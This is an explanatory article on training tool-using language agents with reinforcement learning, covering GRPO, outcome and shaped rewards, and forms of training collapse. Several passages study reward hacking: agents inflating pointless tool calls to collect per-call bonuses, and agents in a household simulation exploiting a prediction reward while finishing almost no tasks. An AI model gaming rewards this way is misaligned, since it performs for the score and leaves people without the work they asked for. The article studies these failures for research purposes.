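# Sparse and shaped rewards in the training of tool-using language agents, and the collapse of exploration

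## How language agents are trained to use tools

A tool-using language agent is a language model connected to other programs, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a database. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, the surrounding software pauses the model, runs the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Wolfe's *Agentic RL* describes this as a loop that alternates between generating text and executing tool calls, and checks after each round whether to stop. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the final answer or the limit on rounds.

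Developers often train language agents to use tools in two stages. In the first, the model imitates examples of good tool use. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts of its own, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Often each attempt gets a single score at the end, called an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the answer was right or the task was done. An outcome reward is simple to compute, but it doesn't show which steps helped. This kind of training has produced capable agents, but also models that stop using their tools or can no longer write valid requests to them. Researchers disagree about how far extra rewards for intermediate steps fix these problems.

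### One question from prompt to grade

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a typical example of how search agents are trained. It trained open Qwen2.5 models to answer factual questions with a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. For one question, the model must find the city and state where the singer behind a perfume named Curious was born. The prompt instructs the model to put its reasoning, search queries and final answer between different pairs of tags. When the model writes a closing search tag, it stops, and the software looks up the query and inserts up to three passages. The model may take at most four actions.

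The trained agent first writes that it needs to find the singer's birthplace, and searches for information on the perfume. The search returns a passage that names Britney Spears. The agent then searches for her birthplace and gets a passage with the answer, McComb, Mississippi. It runs an unnecessary third search for the location of McComb, which Jin and colleagues interpret as the agent checking itself. Finally, it answers "McComb, Mississippi", which exactly matches the grader's stored answer and gets a reward of 1. A model that Jin and colleagues trained without the search tool guesses that the singer is Beyoncé, answers "Houston" and gets a reward of 0.

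| Piece of the rollout | Who wrote it | Does training adjust it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and question | Developers | No |
| Reasoning and query about the perfume | Agent | Yes |
| Passage naming Britney Spears | Search tool | No |
| Reasoning and query about her birthplace | Agent | Yes |
| Passage giving McComb, Mississippi | Search tool | No |
| Reasoning and query about McComb | Agent | Yes |
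| Passage about McComb | Search tool | No |
| Final reasoning and answer | Agent | Yes |

Exact matching can mark a defensible answer wrong. Another of the questions asks for the title of the band Weezer's first album, which is self-titled but often called "The Blue Album". The agent found a passage that gave both names and answered "Weezer". Because the stored answer was "The Blue Album", this counted as a failure, and training would make the actions that led to it less likely.

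The last column of the table needs explanation. Training raises or lowers the probability that the model gives to each token, the word or fragment of a word that it writes at one step. The model did not choose the tokens in a retrieved passage. Verma (2026) points out in *What Broke & Why* that if the training software treats them as though it did, the model is trained to predict the search engine's output. Developers therefore mask those tokens, or leave them out of the update. The model still reads the passages, and they still affect what it writes next.

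Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *VERLTOOL* that tool output is masked because it is "off-policy", meaning that it comes from a source other than the model being trained, and updating on it can make training unstable. Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the mask, and its average scores over seven question sets were 0.431 and 0.343, respectively. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.303 and 0.262.

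The off-policy account probably doesn't fully explain why masking helps. In *SSRL* (2025), the model acts as its own search engine and writes the "retrieved" passages itself, so those tokens are not off-policy, but masking them still improved performance.

### Warm-up, then reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in some of the model's attempts. A model that has never seen a particular tool format may get every call wrong, receive zero reward every time and learn nothing. To prevent this, developers use supervised warm-up, in which they collect correct tool-use transcripts and train the model to reproduce the agent's part of them, token by token. Verma's search agent began with malformed queries and a flat reward. After a short warm-up on a few hundred well-formed transcripts, some attempts passed and others failed, so reinforcement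 learning could strengthen the successful behaviour with the same reward as before.

Warm-up is not always necessary. Jin and colleagues went straight to reinforcement learning with both instruction-tuned models and base models. The instruction-tuned models learned faster, but both kinds ended with similar training rewards. Verma advises skipping the warm-up only if the model already produces well-formed attempts of mixed quality.

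In the second stage, the software alternates between collecting rollouts and updating the policy, which is the model seen as a probability distribution over what to write next. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) formally defines an outcome reward as one where the last token the agent writes receives the reward for the whole rollout and every earlier token receives zero. In the perfume example, the queries that found Britney Spears receive no reward themselves, so any credit they get has to come from the final answer.

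Reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes can teach a model to use a tool more often. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning after warm-up raised the number of working tool calls on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, from below one to about one per rollout, and accuracy also rose. Rewarding outcomes therefore does not always cause the collapses described below.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

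A reward of 1 means little until one knows what to expect on that question. The quantity that drives the update is the advantage, which is how much better a rollout did than expected. An older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, dispenses with the critic. It first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a model for mathematics. The software samples several rollouts for the same prompt and scores each one against the rest of the group:

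advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the agent tries the perfume question eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s.

- The mean is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25.
- The variance is the average squared distance from the mean: (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) ÷ 8 = 0.1875. The standard deviation is its square root, about 0.433.
- Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73.
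- Each wrong rollout gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58.

This follows the version of the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), which divides by the group size when computing the variance. Dividing by one less than the group size, as some software does, would give +1.62 and −0.54. Either way, the advantages add up to zero, and the rarer result gets the advantage of larger magnitude. In Roitman's version, a single success among eight rollouts would get +2.65, and a single failure −2.65. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

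With an outcome reward, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token of an output. In an agent's correct rollout, the useful first query, the superfluous third query and the final answer therefore all get +1.73. In a wrong rollout, a good query gets the same −0.58 as the mistake that followed it. The method relies on averaging over many rollouts, since steps that help should appear more often in the successful ones.

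The update then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. GRPO limits these changes through clipping, a rule it takes from PPO. With Jin and colleagues' setting, once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely than it was when the agent wrote it, the same batch of rollouts stops pushing its probability up.

GRPO needs less memory than PPO because there is no critic to store. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it also tends to need more samples per prompt, because it relies only on comparisons within the group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt, and Jin and colleagues used 5. Wolfe describes GRPO as the most common choice for agents, though not a universal one. The developers of the language model GLM-5.2 switched to PPO for long tasks, where their software split the record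 of each rollout into a varying number of pieces, which made comparison within groups awkward. Jin and colleagues also preferred PPO. In their runs, GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed after many steps, while PPO stayed stable.

### The KL penalty, entropy and pass@k

The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. For each token, *DeepSeekMath* computes a penalty of x − log x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. The penalty is zero when the two models agree and about 0.19 when the policy has made a token twice as likely as the reference model does. A coefficient, 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *Search-R1*, sets how much the penalty counts against the reward. Some methods omit the penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains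 models to use tools in mathematics. In principle, the penalty protects old abilities, such as formatting tool calls correctly, but also slows the learning of new ones.

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. If an agent is equally likely to search or to answer at once, the entropy of that choice is 1 bit; if it searches 99 times in 100, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. Some developers add a small bonus for entropy so that the policy keeps trying alternatives. An agent that has learned when to search should be fairly sure of its choice, so low entropy is not necessarily a problem. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on simple games and a simulated web shop. They found that entropy declined steadily when learning went well, and that sudden rises and erratic swings often accompanied a breakdown in the model's reasoning.

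Pass@k is the share of tasks that at least one of k sampled attempts solves. The perfume question, with two correct rollouts in eight, counts as solved at k = 8, although a single attempt succeeds only a quarter of the time. Comparing pass@k with the single-attempt success rate helps to separate how many tasks a model can solve from how reliably it solves them. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved its model's accuracy under majority voting over several samples, but not its pass@k. The training had apparently made correct answers more frequent on problems the model could already solve sometimes. That model solved mathematics problems in a single turn, so the result is at most a reason to check whether training has the same effect on agents.

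### Text the agent writes for itself

Agents also write text to direct later work, such as a plan, a note to consult some turns later, a system prompt (the standing instructions that a model reads before its task) or an instruction to a sub-agent (another model that does part of the job). The general term here is self-prompting. In the perfume rollout, the agent did this on a small scale when it wrote that it needed to find Spears's birthplace.

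The same signal trains this text and the tool calls, because both consist of tokens that the policy chose and the update treats them alike. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026), for example, explicitly trains both in an agent that composes an image over several rounds. Each action is a structured record that specifies an earlier image to work from, what to change and what to preserve, and includes a written instruction. Training covers the whole record, including the instruction, while tool results, feedback and the history of earlier rounds serve only as context. A note therefore enters the update when the agent writes it, but serves only as input when the software later shows it to the agent again.

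An empty plan in a rollout that happens to succeed gets +1.73, the same as the decisive query. Outcome reward can favour good plans over empty ones only if rollouts with good plans succeed more often, by a margin large enough to detect despite the noise.

### Four things that go by the name of collapse

Researchers use "collapse" for several changes in behaviour that have different symptoms and may need different remedies.

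One problem is tool-use collapse, in which the agent largely stops using its tools. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) trained an agent that answers questions about images and can call visual tools. Within 80 training steps, the rate of tool use fell from around 20% to nearly 2%, while accuracy rose to 59.2%. Judged by accuracy alone, the run would have looked successful.

An agent can also keep calling tools to no purpose, repeating one safe or trivial call. Jin and colleagues show a failed rollout in which the agent sends an identical query about a film twice in a row. Such repetition amounts to collapse only when it appears in most rollouts. Counting calls does not reveal the problem, because the count stays high. The reward can even encourage this behavior. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward for any tool call, useful or not, led to very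 high call rates with many redundant actions.

Loss of the call format looks different. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses* (2026) describes runs on a model of 1.5 billion parameters in which the reward suddenly dropped and the distance from the reference model rose sharply. The model had begun to garble the special markers that open and close a tool call, so the software could no longer recognise its requests, though the model had not entirely lost the underlying skill. Supervised warm-up stabilised this model's training, but a second model still collapsed occasionally.

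The fourth meaning of "collapse" is loss of variety among rollouts, or exploration collapse. Wang and colleagues found that early attempts at a simple betting game contained varied reasoning, while late ones repeated a fixed template, a pattern they named the "Echo Trap". In one run on another game, the spread of rewards fell sharply at step 40, before the average reward collapsed at step 90. Loss of variety can help make the other collapses permanent, because a policy that never samples a useful call gets no evidence that the call would have earned a reward.

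"Reward collapse", the phrase Jin and colleagues use for their GRPO runs, names a falling score. It does not tell us which behaviour changed.

### What different studies can show

Mathematical work on these problems shows what an update rule must do under stated assumptions, but not whether a real training run meets them. Experiments that change only the reward come closest to establishing causes. In *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) tested seven reward designs on an agent that looks up facts in a database. Under one design, the share of questions the agent answered correctly using the tool rose from 3.8% to 9.6% over 250 steps, then fell to zero within 50. The pattern recurred with four different random seeds, so it was probably not due to one unlucky run.

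Measurements taken during training show when a behaviour changed and what changed before it, but by themselves they do not show why. They can still correct misinterpretations of the results. For example, *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) separates the errors that tool calls fix from those they introduce, and both from the model's improvement without tools, so that a rise in accuracy is not mistaken for better tool use. Diagnoses of failed runs can trace a breakdown to particular tokens, but they provide little evidence of how common such breakdowns are, because people investigate the runs that failed.

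Exploration experiments make the agent try more alternatives to test whether too narrow a search was limiting its performance. Transfer tests train the agent on one kind of task and measure its performance on another. They are the only direct way to find out whether, for example, practice at recalling facts helps an agent write code that must pass tests. Observations of deployed systems show that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, but its cause is hard to identify because outsiders seldom know what reward the developers used.

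## Theory: what sparse and shaped rewards do to a policy

GRPO learns only from differences in reward between rollouts of the same prompt. On a hard task with an outcome reward, all rollouts in most groups get the same reward, and the groups with different rewards can still push the agent towards the wrong habit. Short calculations show both effects and what happens to the bonuses that developers add as a remedy.

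### How often a group carries any signal

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p and the software samples G independent rollouts. All of them succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. In both cases every advantage is zero. The share of groups that can change the policy is therefore

informative share = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this share is largest at p = 1/2 and close to G × p when p is small. With groups of eight and p = 1/2, it is about 99%.

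Long tasks push p towards zero. If a task has ten steps, the agent gets each step right 60% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the attempt, then p = 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Only about 4.7% of groups of eight are then informative, and in nearly all the others every rollout fails. If the agent got each step right 80% of the time, about 60% of groups would be informative. With twenty steps at 60%, only about one group in 3,400 would be informative.

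*Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses the same kind of chain to derive how long a fixed policy takes to reach its first success. In the ten-step example, this takes about 21 groups on average, or roughly 170 rollouts. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so the chain exaggerates the difficulty of some tasks, but very low success rates do occur in practice. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, built 1,170 long computing tasks, and an untrained model of 27 billion parameters solved 3.2% of them with one attempt at each. They calculate that all eight rollouts in a group fail 66% of the time at p = 5%, and 92% of the time at p = 1%.

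An all-fail group is worse for training than an all-success group. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) points out that an all-success group already contains the behaviour that training is meant to produce, while an all-fail group contains nothing to reinforce. A single success in a group of eight is only a limited help, because the seven failures all get the same negative advantage. Hu and colleagues observe that the update therefore can't distinguish a near miss from a rollout that made no progress.

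Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much the starting probability matters. They trained models to produce a film quotation, rewarding only the exact string. A 7-billion-parameter model that produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. In groups of eight, about 25% and 4% of groups would be informative at those rates. The two models also differ in size, but Clay and colleagues changed the starting probability directly as well, by fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned to practise the quotation learned quickly, and models fine-tuned to unlearn it failed. They conclude that a sufficiently dense and correct reward, such as partial credit for getting closer to the target string, can teach behaviour that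 a model almost never produces at the start.

Developers can also select prompts by difficulty. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, trained small models on the mathematics problems whose predicted success rate was nearest one half. For the same number of generated tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on one model and 0.8 on another. This selection is less useful when few such problems exist. On the hard problems in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% with sixteen attempts at each, which left a large "dead zone" of problems that gave almost no signal.

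### How a trivial action can win

Informative groups can also teach an agent to abandon a useful tool.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent can answer a question directly or use a tool first. Direct answers are right 30% of the time. Answers that use the tool are right only 25% of the time because the agent still uses it poorly, but with practice they would be right 50% of the time.

Let q be the probability that the agent uses the tool. Its average reward is 0.25q + 0.30(1 − q), which simplifies to 0.30 − 0.05q. Subtracting this average from each option's success rate gives the advantages:

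- tool: 0.25 − (0.30 − 0.05q) = −0.05(1 − q)
- direct answer: 0.30 − (0.30 − 0.05q) = +0.05q

A softmax policy keeps a score, called a logit, for each option and converts the logits into probabilities. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) shows that when training follows the exact average update, each logit moves at a rate equal to the option's probability times its advantage. The tool's logit therefore moves at −0.05q(1 − q) and the direct answer's at +0.05q(1 − q), so the update moves the policy away from the tool for every q between 0 and 1.

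The agent could still avoid abandoning the tool if it got better at using it quickly enough. If q is the fraction of attempts that use the tool, s is the success rate with it, and 0.30 is the success rate without it, the average reward is qs + 0.30(1 − q). A change in the model's weights that raises s by a small amount raises the average reward by only q times that amount. The training signal for improving at the tool is therefore proportional to q, and at q = 1% it is a fiftieth of what it was at q = 50%. If s passes 30% early, the updates begin to increase tool use; otherwise they keep reducing it, and the agent gets less and less practice.

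The decline in tool use slows but doesn't reverse. In this example, the fall from 5% to 1% takes more than three times as long as the fall from 50% to 5%. By then, evidence in the tool's favour is scarce, because the chance that a group of eight rollouts includes a success with the tool is about 10% at q = 5% and 2% at q = 1%. Meanwhile, average accuracy rises from 27.5% to nearly 30%. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, the image-question agent's accuracy also rose as its tool use nearly vanished.

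This derivation leaves out sampling noise, the KL penalty and GRPO's division by the standard deviation. It also treats the decision to use a tool as a single choice, separate from the rest of the rollout. Real tool calls contain many tokens, and *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) derives a further condition under which the total credit on those tokens turns negative. Its proposed remedy includes comparing the average rewards of tool-using and direct rollouts. In the illustration, that comparison would also favour direct answers, because they get a higher average reward until the agent has learned to use the tool.

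Broken calls make the trap worse, even if some of the agent's tool use already works better than answering directly. Suppose the agent answers directly 90% of the time and succeeds in 30% of those attempts, writes a garbled call that always fails 9% of the time, and uses the tool well 1% of the time, with a 50% success rate. The average reward is 27.5%. Direct answers have an advantage of 0.025, and their logit rises at 0.90 × 0.025 = 0.0225. Skilled tool use has an advantage of 0.225, but its logit rises at 0.01 × 0.225 = 0.00225. The worse option gains ten times as fast, and it gains at all only because the garbled calls pull the average reward below 30%.

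Mei and Osband call this self-trapping. In their example, three actions give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with 1% on the best, 5% on the second and 94% on the worst. Ordinary policy gradient moves toward the second-best action and takes over 7,000 iterations to move away from it. The outcome depends heavily on the initial policy. In the earlier *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a policy that began with 5% on the best action and 1% on the second came close to the optimum within 100 iterations.

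Those calculations use exact averages, while a real agent learns only from what it samples. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) measures how fast a method commits to an action it keeps sampling. Under softmax policy gradient, if the agent samples only one action, the total probability of the others shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. The paper proves that a method can reliably reach the best action only if it commits slowly to inferior ones.

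Mei and Osband propose giving very little weight to rare actions that did badly. They prove that this removes the trap when each action has its own logit, but give a counterexample in which situations share parameters, as in a language model. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) studies similar dynamics for whole patterns of reasoning, and finds that training eventually favours the pattern with the highest success rate. That result assumes each pattern's success rate is constant, but the success rate of a tool the agent has not yet mastered depends on how much the agent practises with it.

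### The shaping theorem

An obvious remedy is to pay the agent for progress before it can finish the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when such payments leave the best policy unchanged. Their setting is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that gives each state a score. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

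F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, so a reward k steps later is weighted by γ^k. The theorem is that a policy is optimal with the added reward if and only if it is optimal without it.

To see why, add up the discounted payments over a rollout that visits states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In this telescoping sum, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all but the first and last cancel. If the potential is zero whenever a rollout ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent cannot influence. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that the final potential must be zero in tasks of finite length. For software that controls a language agent, *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that undiscounted shaping shifts every policy's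 average reward by the same constant, but its experiments set the potential to zero everywhere and reward only the final result.

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) gives a second proof, which shows that shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions does not change.

In the perfume question from the previous section, the potential might be 0 at the start, 0.4 once the agent has read the singer's name, 0.8 once it has read her birthplace, and 0 again after the answer. Without discounting, the two useful searches each receive a shaping reward of 0.4, the redundant third search receives 0, and the final answer receives −0.8 in addition to the grader's reward, so the shaping rewards sum to zero.

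A bonus for each tool call has a different effect. The table adds 0.1 per call to the earlier illustration, assuming that the agent can make at most four calls and that pointless calls don't affect accuracy.

| Behaviour | Average outcome reward | With 0.1 per call |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One clumsy call | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| One skilled call | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Four pointless calls, then a direct answer | 0.30 | 0.70 |

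Developers try the bonus because it makes a clumsy call score higher than a direct answer. But it also makes four pointless calls score higher than one skilled call. A clumsy agent gains 0.30 by making three extra calls and only 0.25 by mastering the tool. The best possible agent would master the tool and still make the extra calls.

The theorem doesn't cover the ordinary bonus even if Φ is defined as 0.1 times the number of calls so far, which is possible because a language agent's state includes its whole history. Each call would then add 0.1 to the reward, exactly as the bonus does, but the theorem also requires the potential to return to zero at the end. An agent that made four calls would therefore lose 0.4 when it gave its final answer, and the ordinary bonus includes no such deduction.

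According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any added reward that is not potential-based may make an inferior policy optimal unless one assumes more about the task. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to such rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) adds that repeated bonuses can favour longer rollouts or delayed endings. Rewarding a milestone only once stops the bonuses from accumulating, but can still change which rollout is best.

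### Why valid shaping cancels in GRPO

GRPO as usually applied to agents adds up a rollout's rewards and compares the total with the rest of the group. With undiscounted potential-based shaping, rollout i gets

Rᵢ + Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

Because the final potential is zero and every rollout in the group starts from the same prompt, shaping adds the same constant to every rollout's total reward. Subtracting the group mean removes this constant, so the advantages are the same as without shaping. A group of eight failures still produces no update, and the clumsy tool in the tool illustration stays five points behind.

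The guarantee of potential-based shaping and its lack of effect have the same source. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) shows that, for an older kind of learner that stores an estimate of each action's value, potential-based rewards produce the same updates as adding the potential to the initial estimates. Shaping therefore gives such a learner a head start, but GRPO stores no such estimates, so shaping can't help it in this way.

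Some developers leave the final potential nonzero so that the shaping rewards still affect the comparison. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), a model scores the quality of reasoning, and the shaping rewards add up to its score for the finished response. The paper presents this as policy-invariant shaping, but the guarantee for finite tasks requires a final potential of zero. The final score is generally not zero, so the term acts as a second reward for reasoning that the scoring model rates highly.

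Hu and colleagues openly give up the guarantee. Their software generates the correct result of every stage before it creates the task, so it can score progress after each turn by comparing the agent's files with the right answer. The reward is 1 for passing, plus 0.25 times the final progress score. In one group of eight attempts to repair a retail database, none passed. Two submitted incomplete work, five ran out of space for text, and one finished the database but never submitted it. The progress score ranks these attempts, which an outcome reward would treat alike.

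Any passing rollout earns 1.25 and no failing one earns more than 0.25, so a single pass always beats a single failure. But a policy that never passes can still earn more on average than one that sometimes does. A policy that passes 10% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing averages 0.125, while one that always completes 60% of the work and never passes averages 0.15. To make the score hard to exploit, Hu and colleagues accepted a task only if 14 deliberate attempts to game it all scored zero. On one benchmark, the trained model solved 65% more tasks than the starting model when allowed five attempts, but that comparison does not separate the effect of the progress reward from that of the new training tasks.

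### How normalisation amplifies a small bonus

Developers often make bonuses small so that they can't outweigh the reward for a correct answer. In GRPO, this protection fails when no answer in the group is correct.

Suppose all eight rollouts answer wrongly and one gets a bonus of 0.1 for calling a tool. The mean is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is about 0.0331, so the advantage of that rollout is (0.1 − 0.0125) ÷ 0.0331, or about +2.65. A lone correct answer with a reward of 1.0 would get the same advantage, because multiplying every reward by the same number scales the numerator and denominator equally. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when only two reward values occur, the higher one gets an advantage equal to the square root of the ratio of lower-reward to higher-reward rollouts, which is √7 here. A bonus of 0.001 would work almost as well. The effect fades only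 when the differences between rewards are about as small as the tiny constant that software adds to avoid division by zero.

The same bonus does little harm when another rollout in the group answers correctly. If one rollout earns 1.0, another earns the 0.1 bonus for a wrong answer and six earn nothing, their advantages are about +2.63, −0.11 and −0.42. The update still discourages the rollout with the bonus, though less than it discourages the six that earned nothing. But in the ten-step example above, all-fail groups outnumber informative ones by about twenty to one, so in most groups only the bonus can drive learning.

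Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied this effect in agents that do household tasks in a text-based simulation. At each step, the agent predicted features of its next observation and received a reward of 0.1 times the change in its accuracy. These rewards telescope, so they could add at most 0.1 to a rollout's total, compared with a reward of 10 for success. Even so, the agents that kept this reward under ordinary normalisation collapsed into predicting perfectly while using all 50 steps and completing almost no tasks. They had found situations uneventful enough to be fully predictable, a practical version of the "dark room" puzzle of why an agent that wants to avoid surprise wouldn't simply sit in the dark.

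Reducing the coefficient did not help. With values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9, and success ended at 0% or 1%. Advantages above 2.65 were possible because this software normalised up to 200 individual steps together rather than a few rollout totals. When Wang kept the reward but stopped dividing by the standard deviation, success rose to 51.6%, close to the 49.5% of ordinary training without the prediction reward. Removing both the division and the prediction reward gave 52.6%, so without the division the reward no longer did harm, but it did not help either. Most of these comparisons used single runs, but the rise from near zero is far larger than the noise.

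Amplification alone didn't produce a complete collapse. Random rewards with the same variance, which the agent could not deliberately earn, cut success to 23.4%. Ordinary runs did not collapse either, although they included a small penalty for invalid actions that was normalised in the same way. Dropping all-fail groups from the update also prevented the collapse, but success reached only 39.6%, perhaps because this discarded 23% to 77% of the data at each step.

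### Credit for single steps

Valid shaping cancels in the total reward, so it can help only if the training method gives different steps different credit. One common rule credits each step with all the reward that follows it. With undiscounted shaping, this credit is R − Φ(s), where s is the state before the step. The potential Φ(s) does not depend on the action chosen in s, so on average it favours no action over another. Subtracting it can reduce noise, but does not directly reward the step that made progress.

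To reward individual steps, a potential-based method must credit each step with its own change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If Φ is the true probability of eventual success, this change measures how much the step helped or hurt. If Φ is wrong, the method can reward unhelpful steps. The shaping theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns total rewards.

Other methods combine the two levels. *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training agents on the rollout's advantage plus a weighted local advantage, which compares an action's return with the average of a smaller group. The local advantage can reveal a good decision inside a failed rollout if other rollouts succeed. If every rollout fails and only outcomes earn reward, the local comparison provides no signal either, because the local returns are all zero,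 as *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* proves.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works around this cancellation. After a rollout, the method shows the model written advice about the task and measures how probable each token it wrote is, given that advice. Tokens with above-average support get a positive reward and the others a negative one. These rewards add up to zero within each step, so they would vanish from the total reward that GRPO uses. The method therefore normalises them separately and adds them to the advantage token by token. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 94.5% of household tasks, compared with 75.0% for GRPO. The advice itself may account for part of that gain, since ordinary GRPO had no access to it. Zhang and colleagues note that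 their rewards can be written as differences in a potential, but that the guarantee for potential-based shaping would require a fixed potential that depends only on the state.

Estimating the probability of success can take a lot of computation. Singh and colleagues cut each solution to a mathematics problem at five points and sampled four continuations from each. The share of continuations that reached the right answer served as the potential, and each segment's credit was the change in that share. After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way was 1.5 points more accurate than one trained with outcome rewards alone. But the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. Given the same number of tokens, the method made 50 updates, compared with 584 for outcome rewards alone, and finished 14.3 points behind. With equal training time, it was still 7.8 points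 behind. These were single-turn problems without tools. Agents could require more computation, because each continuation may need its own copy of the files or website as they stood halfway through a task.

Accurate credit can also fail when its weight is too high. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues gave the step-level reward a high weight and compared the direction of its updates with an independent estimate. The two stayed closely aligned throughout, but accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. Entropy rose and the policy moved far from its starting point, consistent with their suggestion that training had over-optimised the reward.

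A cheaper option is to have a language model judge progress. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that, unless developers can justify another use, these judgements should enter training only as a potential, so that mistaken judgements cannot change which policy is best. This still holds if the potential changes during training, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. The theorem did not cover the prediction reward in the household experiments because, as Wang explains, its potential scored the agent's own predictions, so the agent could raise the score by changing what it predicted or where it went.

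The theorem identifies the best policy when all its conditions hold, but it does not show that training will reach that policy. In the trap that Mei and Osband analyse, a policy can stay near an inferior action for longer than any real training run lasts, even with correct rewards and exact updates.

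## Controlled comparisons of reward designs

Theory shows which bonuses can mislead an agent, but not whether a real model will learn to exploit them or how long that takes. Researchers test this by training the same model on the same tasks several times with different rewards. Sun and Kazakov's comparison is unusually detailed, covering seven reward designs for one agent.

### Seven rewards on a knowledge graph

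The agent answers questions from the Complex WebQuestions dataset by exploring Freebase, a knowledge graph (a database that stores facts as links between entities). Two of its four commands list the kinds of link that lead into or out of an entity. The other two list the entities at the far end of a chosen link. Entities appear as codes such as m.0d3k14, and a query that finds nothing returns an empty list. The agent can issue commands in at most five rounds.

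Qwen2.5-7B first learned to imitate 5,000 transcripts that a program had assembled from correct paths through the graph. Reinforcement learning then used GRPO with groups of eight. The table gives results on 3,531 test questions. "Correct via tool" means the answer was right and contained, word for word, an entity the tool had returned.

| Reward | What else changed | Exact match | Correct via tool | Calls per question |
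|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Nothing | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 to 1 |
| Outcome and steps | Nothing | 32.5% | 0.03% | 1.0 |
| Command variety, step 100 | Nothing | 32.2% | 3.03% | 2.3 |
| Command variety, step 400 | KL penalty five times as strong | 38.4% | 3.77% | 3.0 |
| Retrieval, step 250 | Started from the model in the row above | 39.5% | 9.57% | 3.0 |
| Retrieval, step 300 | As above | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0 |
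| Command variety, step 500 | Warm-up on the agent's own successes | 40.0% | 5.81% | 3.0 |

The outcome reward gave half its points for an exact match and half for word overlap with the correct answer. None of the trained model's answers was in a valid format, so it scored zero. Sun and Kazakov repeated the run with *Search-R1*'s settings, rewarding only exact matches, and the model again scored zero. However, 36% of this second model's outputs contained the correct answer, so it had kept some knowledge but lost the format. A control run with random rewards scored higher than both, at 5.0%.

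The poor starting point probably contributed. After the warm-up, the model made about five calls per question but matched the correct answer only 0.1% of the time. At that rate, by the formula in the previous section, about 0.8% of groups would provide a learning signal when only exact matches count.

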